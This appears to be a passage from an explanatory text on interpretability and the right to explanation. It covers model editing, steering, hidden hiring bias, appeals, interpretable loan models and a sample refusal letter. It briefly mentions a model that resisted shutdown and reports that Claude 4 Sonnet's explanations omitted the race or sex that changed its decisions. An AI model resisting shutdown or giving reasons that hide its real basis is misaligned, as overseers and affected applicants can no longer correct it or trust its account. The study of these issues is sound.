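A developer who wants to correct a fact in a model might first find where the model stores it, then edit that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this approach on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that it knew. They located each fact with a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal activity. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
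2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 46.2%, those layers would score:

(46.2 − 0.1) ÷ (92.3 − 0.1) = 0.5

The researchers then used an editing method called ROME, which alters the weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They edited each fact at several layers and checked whether the edits worked best in the layers where tracing had located the fact.

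Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located a fact. At layer 6, the usual target of the editing method ROME, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had found there (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers, there was almost no relationship between the tracing results and editing success. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, including layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored.

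Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. That would fit the case of the model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still seemed to contain the old fact. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and across all variants tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

These were simple facts in small models. Tracing did help by pointing to the last part of the subject's name as an important position, and ROME works better on average when it targets that position. But finding where a model holds information did not reliably show where to intervene.

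### Steering with features and with words

Developers can also try to control a model by turning up an internal feature while it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with telling the model what to do, using 500 concepts and two small open models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Each method had to make a model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests.

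Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which punishes a low mark on any of the three. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores:

3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

An answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the request scores 0.

The researchers also tested how well each method recognised a concept in a text. They measured the chance that a method rates a random passage containing the concept higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

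| Method | Recognising the concept (up to 1) | Steering the model (up to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by testing it on examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
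| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe recognised concepts about as well as any method but was almost useless for steering. When the researchers chose autoencoder features that recognised the concepts better, steering got slightly worse. Prompting steered best, although it requires no knowledge of the model's insides. Even prompting got less than half of the maximum score.

Later work got better results from the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought that many features in AxBench had poor labels. They chose and labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. On several of the sites, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, a common way of giving a model extra training. The features still steered less well than prompting.

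Part of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But the features scored almost as high as prompting for including the concept, which easier concepts alone don't explain. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for judging autoencoders, but a company that only wants a model to behave differently can reasonably start with prompting.

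### A bias missing from the written reasoning

Instructions can also fail when it matters. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models which job applicants to interview. They used real information technology CVs and changed the names to suggest a black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

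The instructions worked with short, artificial prompts. In four open-weight models, the interview rates for black and white applicants differed by less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a description of the company from its careers page. One model's gap grew to 11 points, and three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The models favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers removed phrases about diversity from the company description.

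The models' reasoning gave no sign of this. The researchers examined the 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned either. As with Miguel Garcia's loan applications, the bias showed only when someone compared the outcomes.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' internal activity:

1. They gave the model a separate set of artificial cases and averaged its activity for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction, u, that tracks race or sex.
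2. They found the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
3. As the model read each CV, they moved its activity, v, to the midpoint at every layer:

new activity = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u measures how far the activity extends along the direction. If the group averages are 2 and 4, the midpoint is 3. CVs with values of 4.6 and 1.8 both move to 3, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the applicants apart.

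The edit typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which deleting names from a CV would not hide. However, it lowered scores on a general test of knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Interpretability gave the researchers control here, but they didn't need to understand much about the model. They had found a direction that tracked race, but they didn't know how race affected the decision or why a company description triggered the bias. They also had to choose what to neutralise, and an edit for race won't help an applicant whom the model marks down for an informal letter. An employer that rents a commercial model can't make such an edit because it doesn't have the weights.

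### Appeals with and without explanations

The refused loan applicant has no such tools, and even a true explanation won't get the decision reversed if nobody at the bank has the authority to reconsider it.

Some people can get a decision changed without an explanation. In an online service for money claims in England and Wales, an algorithm sets the instalments when someone admits a debt and asks for time to pay. Anyone unhappy with the result can ask a judge to reconsider. The judge can use the person's income and expenses to set a better schedule without knowing how the algorithm chose the first one. The GDPR's right to human intervention can help in the same way, if the human really makes a new decision.

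Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, cite the stronger view of the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban that contestation without an explanation is a "meaningless endeavour". That is too strong for an appeal in which someone decides the whole case again. It is closer to true when the reviewer starts from the machine's result and asks the applicant what is wrong with it, because the applicant can't answer without knowing what the result is based on.

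### When an explanation discourages appeals

Explanations can also make people less likely to appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. A November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the average answers on a seven-point scale.

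With an explanation, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they read how it had reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, the average participant leaned towards appealing. The release doesn't give the spread of the answers, so readers can't calculate a standardised effect size.

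The researchers present the result as good news for trust in the courts. It could be, since a hopeless appeal costs the person money and delays other people's cases. But someone who has suffered a mistake should appeal, and a lower average doesn't show who gave up. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly:

| | Appeals by the 100 wrongly treated | Appeals by the other 900 | All appeals |
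|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| An explanation that only reassures | 45 | 405 | 450 |
| An explanation that reveals mistakes | 80 | 370 | 450 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a quarter. If every justified appeal succeeds, the reassuring explanation leaves 15 more people with a wrong ruling, while the revealing one leaves 20 fewer. The averages from Dublin are consistent with either explanation.

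The researchers attribute 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling that the court had shown respect. A polite, fluent account could produce that feeling even if it gave the wrong reasons, although the study doesn't seem to have tested this. Respect matters in its own right, but a court can show it in ways that also give people some influence. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that a hearing, as well as a more understandable ruling, narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges.

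Imagining a lost case is also very different from losing one. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of the effects on individuals whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the United Kingdom. So it isn't known whether explanations there stop people from bringing appeals they would win.

### Dependence on the state and on experts

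Pamuk's deeper worry is that even a true and useful explanation can make people more dependent. As in the child-protection example, a counterfactual helps someone get what she wants. But if she badly needs the result, she has to follow advice she can't question.

In the visa case, a student might learn from a counterfactual that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted two phrases from her posts. Other students would then avoid those phrases, and the government would gain power over what they say without defending the policy. Pamuk adds that such advice treats the refusal as the person's own failing. And when people comply, they make the system's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

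Pamuk illustrates the other kind of dependence, on experts who can read technical disclosures, with a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The tool scores the risk of harm to children reported to the authorities. The county was unusually open about it, publishing much of its data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations and an ethics study.

Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Others found racial disparities in its predictions, though staff had limited these disparities by not trusting the predictions, and one critic argued that the tool discriminates against the poor. Families can't settle this dispute themselves. In Pamuk's view, officials never publicly justified the trade-offs they had made, so their openness let experts study the tool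 but gave families little control over it.

Depending on experts isn't always bad, though. People also depend on lawyers, and a lawyer working on their behalf gives them more control. Outsiders would have found it much harder to detect the disparities without the county's data. Pamuk accepts that openness can help people contest decisions, especially compared with complete secrecy.

Pamuk favours a justification of the whole system, in which governments would explain why they set it a particular goal, how they trained it to pursue that goal, how well it does so, and who gains or loses as a result. Politicians and the public could then argue about those choices in hearings, in the press or through protests.

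The British exam grades are Pamuk's strongest example. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. People could connect that choice to the unfairness they saw, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts. Pamuk notes that the formula had proper authorisation and broke no law, so people exercised control through politics.

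It is hard to know how much the explanation contributed to this. Students received their results at the same time and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, so the harm was obvious before anyone studied the government's reasons. When people receive separate letters about loans or benefits, someone would first have to collect the cases and show the pattern.

### Contestation as the test of an explanation

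If explanations can reassure people without helping them, a better test is whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as the main purpose of the GDPR right. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* asks what the test would require when courts use AI, and identifies three choices:

- whether to explain the system in general or the particular output
- whether an explanation must be faithful, or may be a plausible approximation
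- whether to use a system that people can interpret even if it is less accurate.

Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that the right choices depend on why it matters that people can contest decisions. If it matters because it corrects errors, a court could weigh the mistakes that an explanation would help people find against the burden of providing it. If it matters because people deserve respect as reasoning beings, they should be able to argue their case even when it won't change the result. Metikoš and van Domselaar lean towards a third approach, based on seeing people as social beings and asking whether they can use the right in practice.

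Two existing systems show how hard the choices are. ADELE, developed for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict case outcomes but offers only a general account of how it works. A litigant could use that account to question whether a court should rely on the tool, but not to find out what went wrong in her own case. INACIA, a Brazilian system based on a language model, sorts cases by their legal merit and gives specific reasons. If a court adopts those reasons, she can challenge them as bad law whether or not they produced the output. But if the output actually depended on something else, such as her lawyer's writing style, she could refute every reason without discovering that.

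So the test favours justifications as well as specific, faithful explanations. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue, like Vredenburgh, that people need to know both how the system works and why a decision is supposed to be right.

Researchers could measure this by giving people a mixture of correct and incorrect decisions, with and without explanations, and counting the appeals:

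usefulness for contestation = appeal rate after wrong decisions − appeal rate after right decisions

In the example with 1,000 rulings, this difference is zero both without an explanation and with the reassuring one, because people appeal at the same rate whether or not the court made a mistake. With the revealing explanation, it is 80% − 41% = 39 percentage points. An explanation that raised trust but left the difference at zero would help the court more than the people who lost.

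The test has limits. A person the bank was right to refuse may still need an explanation to plan her finances, even though she has nothing to contest. A good explanation can also fail the test because the appeal body is slow or biased, so anyone using the test has to check the appeals as well.

### How explanations help people gain control

Explanation is still useful, especially when it identifies something a person can change, such as the faulty training examples behind Claude's language-switching. Researchers used an ordinary prompt to regain control of the model that resisted shutdown, but they knew what to write because of the explanation.

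An explanation can also help people appeal a decision. If the bank tells the applicant which income figure it used, she can send payslips to correct a clerk's mistake, and if it mentions the gap in her employment, she can point to her letter about childcare. Robodebt claimants who knew about the averaging could use old payslips to show what they had earned in each fortnight.

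## What can an affected person be told when the model cannot be explained?

Nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model refused a loan, but the bank still has to write to the applicant. It can offer four main substitutes for a full explanation.

| What the bank does | What the applicant can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a model that people can read | Check her own score line by line | Why the bank counts those factors, unless it tells her |
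| Has a person decide and give reasons | Dispute the reasons with that person | How far a model influenced the person |
| Publishes the system's aims, data and error rates | Object to how the bank treats applicants in general | Whether her own refusal was a mistake |
| Lets auditors and advocates test the model | Get help from someone who can compare many cases | Anything they didn't test |

### Models built to be understood

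*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should start with models people can read. If an explanation matched a bank's opaque model perfectly, the bank could discard the model and use the explanation instead. Some applicants get a false explanation when the match is imperfect.

One readable design is the additive model, which gives each input factor its own curve and adds up the results:

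score = f₁(income) + f₂(years in job) + f₃(debt)

The bank can print the curves, and an applicant can find her place on each. The loan formula used earlier is the simplest case, where every curve is a straight line.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, an American risk score that uses more than 130 factors. In one Florida county, a short list of rules predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can see at once which rule applies to him, and can object that the first one uses only his age and sex.

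Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in a person's record is:

130 factors: 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

3 factors: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models predicted as well as opaque ones, and suspects that this is common because a dataset often permits many equally accurate models, probably including a simple one.

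Broader evidence mostly supports this for data in tables. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither additive models nor neural networks were consistently more accurate. Networks tended to do better with more data and more input factors, which a large bank would have, but their advantage has narrowed over time.

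Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested their own additive model on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. They also tested it on cases unlike its training data, using 40 datasets where the task was to predict a number, and its accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading program for boosted trees. This would matter to a bank in a recession, although the second test didn't cover yes-or-no tasks such as predicting default. The model also considers every pair of factors, and 30 factors make 435 pairs, far more than an applicant could read.

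In lending, however, boosted trees beat simple logistic regression, the usual method behind scorecards, by a margin that institutions are unwilling to give up, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. An additive model with curves might close part of that gap, but a bank can't know in advance which readable method will do best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into two groups. The methods that aim for the simplest models also took much longer to train.

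Rudin proposes that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate their readable alternatives were. This seems a sensible minimum for lenders, because it would make them try the alternatives and let a regulator judge whether a small gain in accuracy justifies losing clear reasons.

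### When the file is text

An additive model needs named factors, and the applicant's letter about her gap in employment doesn't supply any. The bank should first check whether reading the text improves its predictions. *LendNova* (2026) describes a language model that predicts default directly from credit text. It scored 3.63% lower than the industry's conventional model on a standard measure of how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones. A frontier model may do better, but the bank would have to show this.

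If the text helps, a language model can read it without making the decision. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a language model writes ten yes-or-no questions in plain language, the system answers them for each case, and a logistic regression turns the answers into a decision. The reasons given in one sample refusal are heavy use of revolving credit and an account over 60 days in arrears, both of which an applicant can check against her credit report. When the researchers asked the language model to judge applicants directly, it labelled 81% of them "at risk", although only half were.

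For the loan applicant, one question might be "Does the file explain the gap in employment?" If the recorded answer is "no", she can show that it is wrong by pointing to her letter explaining the gap, even if nobody knows why the model misread the file. Of the designs available for text, this one seems the most useful to her.

Similar designs exist for images. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical head or throat, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a system in which one model describes the image in words and another classifies it from those words alone. A person can inspect the evidence each system used, but not how the first scored two heads as similar or how the second produced its description.

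Developers can also build a language model around concepts that people recognise. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained one such model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It passes most of its computation through a layer of concepts just before it produces each word. There are over 33,000 labelled concepts, and how much each one added to an output can be calculated exactly.

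Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a slightly different set of benchmarks, while five of those models averaged 45.4%. The comparison models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability lowers performance. In controlled comparisons, Madsen and colleagues found that interpretability lowered performance only slightly, and by no more in bigger models.

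However, the model is not fully readable. It can use 32 labelled concepts at a time alongside 128 unlabelled ones, and about a tenth of its output bypasses the concept layer. Ordinary network layers also determine which concepts are active. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off in which a strict concept layer can lose information that its concepts don't cover, and adding a side channel to restore that information makes the explanation less complete.

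### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman argues that what needs explaining is the final decision, and that an opaque system may support it if a person can justify the decision without citing the system. This rules out most systems that recommend the decision itself. Buijsman gives three examples of better roles:

- A system for suspected sepsis proposes hypotheses and further tests, and doctors make the diagnosis from the test results.
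- In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each mammogram independently, and a woman had further tests if either raised a concern.
- A health insurer's system pays out claims that score highly, and an employee decides all the others without its help.

The insurer's arrangement would suit the bank. The model could approve loans but never refuse them, and a loan officer would decide the remaining cases without seeing the model's score or summary. Every refused applicant would then get reasons from the officer who made the decision.

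The officer could still end up rubber-stamping refusals. She would know that the model had not approved any of the files on her desk, which is a hint to refuse them. Buijsman cites a 2024 experiment on financial risk by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people followed advice because it came from an AI, even when it contradicted their own assessment. The bank could weaken the hint by mixing in files that the model would have approved, without telling the officer which they were.

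A bank that shows officers a model's recommendation can measure its influence. Suppose it gives the same 100 old applications to two groups of officers, telling one group that the model recommends approving them all and the other that it recommends refusing them all. If the first group refuses 30 and the second refuses 80, the recommendation determined the outcome in about 50 cases. An officer who cites only the applicant's debts may then be sincere but still leave out the recommendation that changed the decision.

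A summary is harder to guard against than a score. If the model's summary omits the applicant's letter about childcare, an officer who reads only the summary can reason carefully and still reach a bad decision. The reasons she gives won't reveal the omission, because she doesn't know about it. Buijsman's proposal therefore works only if the officer reads the original file, which would remove much of the saving that led the bank to use a language model.

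The arrangement can also hide unequal treatment. If the model rarely approves people with unusual careers, they will wait longer and face a stricter check than others. An applicant given only the officer's reasons for a refusal would not learn this. Where Article 86 of the AI Act applies, the bank would also have to describe the system's role.

### Publishing how the system works

Loi and colleagues proposed in 2021 that organisations disclose what an opaque system is for, how they turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the system meets it. Buijsman's similar 2024 framework also covers biases and how well human oversight and appeals work. An organisation can provide all of this without looking inside the model.

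A bank might disclose that its goal is to lend to people who will repay, that it trained its model to predict whether a borrower will miss three payments within two years, and that officers overrule the model in 1% of cases. If it also reported that 40% of appeals succeed, a consumer group could argue that the officers are not really reviewing the model's decisions. People could also object to using missed payments as the measure, since someone who misses three after an illness may still repay in full.

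Buijsman accepts that such information is more useful for challenging a system than for challenging a single decision. Disclosure is therefore better suited to meeting the public's claim to know how powerful institutions use AI.

Even public agencies may not have the information. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* cites a study of American federal agencies in which nearly half of 157 uses of AI involved commercial suppliers. The Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency controls, and suppliers often claim that their code and data are trade secrets. The essay recommends that governments make disclosure a condition of their contracts. A bank could do the same when it rents a model, though a small bank has little power to set terms for a frontier developer.

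### Auditors and advocates

An advocate who works for many refused applicants can look for patterns in their letters, but small effects will escape her. In the loan test described earlier, a sentence about religion shifted approvals by 3.7 percentage points. Among 50 clients, that is about two decisions:

0.037 × 50 ≈ 1.9

Nobody could distinguish that from chance. The researchers found the effect because they could submit 2,500 applications in different versions. Auditors and advocates therefore need permission to run the version of the bank's model that made the decisions.

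People without access to a model can also draw the wrong conclusion about it. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS by fitting a simple formula to its scores, and claimed that they depended on race. Rudin argues that the formula didn't show this, because COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The unequal scores could still be unfair, but the remedy would be different.

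An auditor's report covers the whole system, so the applicant still needs someone to apply it to her case, which is a reason to fund advocates as well as audits. An advocate could submit her file without the employment gap and give the result to whoever hears the appeal.

### Are high-level rules still cheap?

Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation assumes that institutions can supply high-level rules as explanations at a tolerable cost. *The Right to Explanation* calls such explanations "both possible and cheap" for algorithms, because a simpler model can imitate a complex one.

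That was reasonable for a model with 20 named factors. When a frontier model reads an applicant's whole file, the bank has to invent the factors before it can fit a simpler model, and then check how often the two models agree. If they nearly always agree, the bank should just use the simpler model, as Rudin argues. If they often disagree, the bank would be giving many applicants a rule that didn't decide their cases.

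The bank can still easily publish its lending policy and the instructions it gives the model, with its reasons for both. This lets people comment on the policy, which is part of what Vredenburgh wants. But it doesn't tell them how to get a loan approved, because the model's output may also depend on factors the policy doesn't mention. The premise therefore holds for the rules the bank has written, but not for the rule the model has learned. The bank can avoid this problem by using the language model to answer questions about the applicant's file, and then making the decision with a published scorecard.

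### Drafting the refusal letter

Suppose the bank has not done that. The language model summarised the applicant's file and scored it 41 out of 100, and a loan officer confirmed the refusal. In the draft below, "known" means the bank has a record, "checkable" means someone can test the statement, and "unknowable" means nobody can currently establish the answer. The figures are invented.

| What the bank writes | Status | Challenge it permits |
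|---|---|---|
| "A language model scored your file 41. We approve at 60. A loan officer read the model's summary but not your full file." | Known | Ask for someone with authority to read the whole file |
| "We enclose everything the model received and the summary it wrote." | Known | Point out missing documents, or facts the summary omits |
| "The summary gives your income as 30,000 euros and mentions a 14-month gap in employment." | Checkable against her payslips and letter | Correct the facts and have the file scored again |
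| "We scored your file 20 times unchanged and 20 times without the gap. It passed once unchanged and 17 times without the gap." | Checkable by running the same version again | Argue that time spent on childcare should not count |
| "Our lending policy has no rule about gaps in employment." | Known | Object that the bank applied a standard nobody had adopted |
| "The model gave your debts as its reason. Without them, your file passed only twice in 20 attempts, so we do not rely on that reason." | Checkable | Hold the bank to this if it later cites her debts |
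| "Changing your name to suggest another nationality made no difference in 20 attempts." | Checkable, but only for her name | Ask a regulator to test many files |
| "We cannot list everything that affected your score, or state the rule the model followed." | Unknowable | Object to the use of this model and ask for a decision without it |
| "We do not know whether you would have repaid the loan." | Unknowable | Offer new evidence, such as a contract for a better-paid job |

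The tests need only 80 runs of the model, which software can automate. But they show only that the gap mattered in this file, and changing one thing at a time can miss a second problem that was enough for a refusal by itself. So before advising her, the bank should make all the changes it plans to recommend together in the file and score it again.

She also has to trust that the bank ran the tests honestly. The bank should keep the same version of the model until her time to appeal has passed, so that an advocate can repeat the tests. If she appeals, the person who hears the case should read the original file before seeing the score.

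The full list is too long for most people, and EU law requires the information to be concise. The bank could use the first page for the gap, the facts it relied on and how to appeal, and attach the rest.

It is uncertain whether such a letter would satisfy the EU court, which requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The bank can describe the procedure exactly and name one factor that its tests showed made a difference, but it admits that it can't state the rule the model followed. A national court might accept the letter as the best available explanation, or it might decide that a bank that can't state the principles it applied shouldn't have used the model to refuse her.
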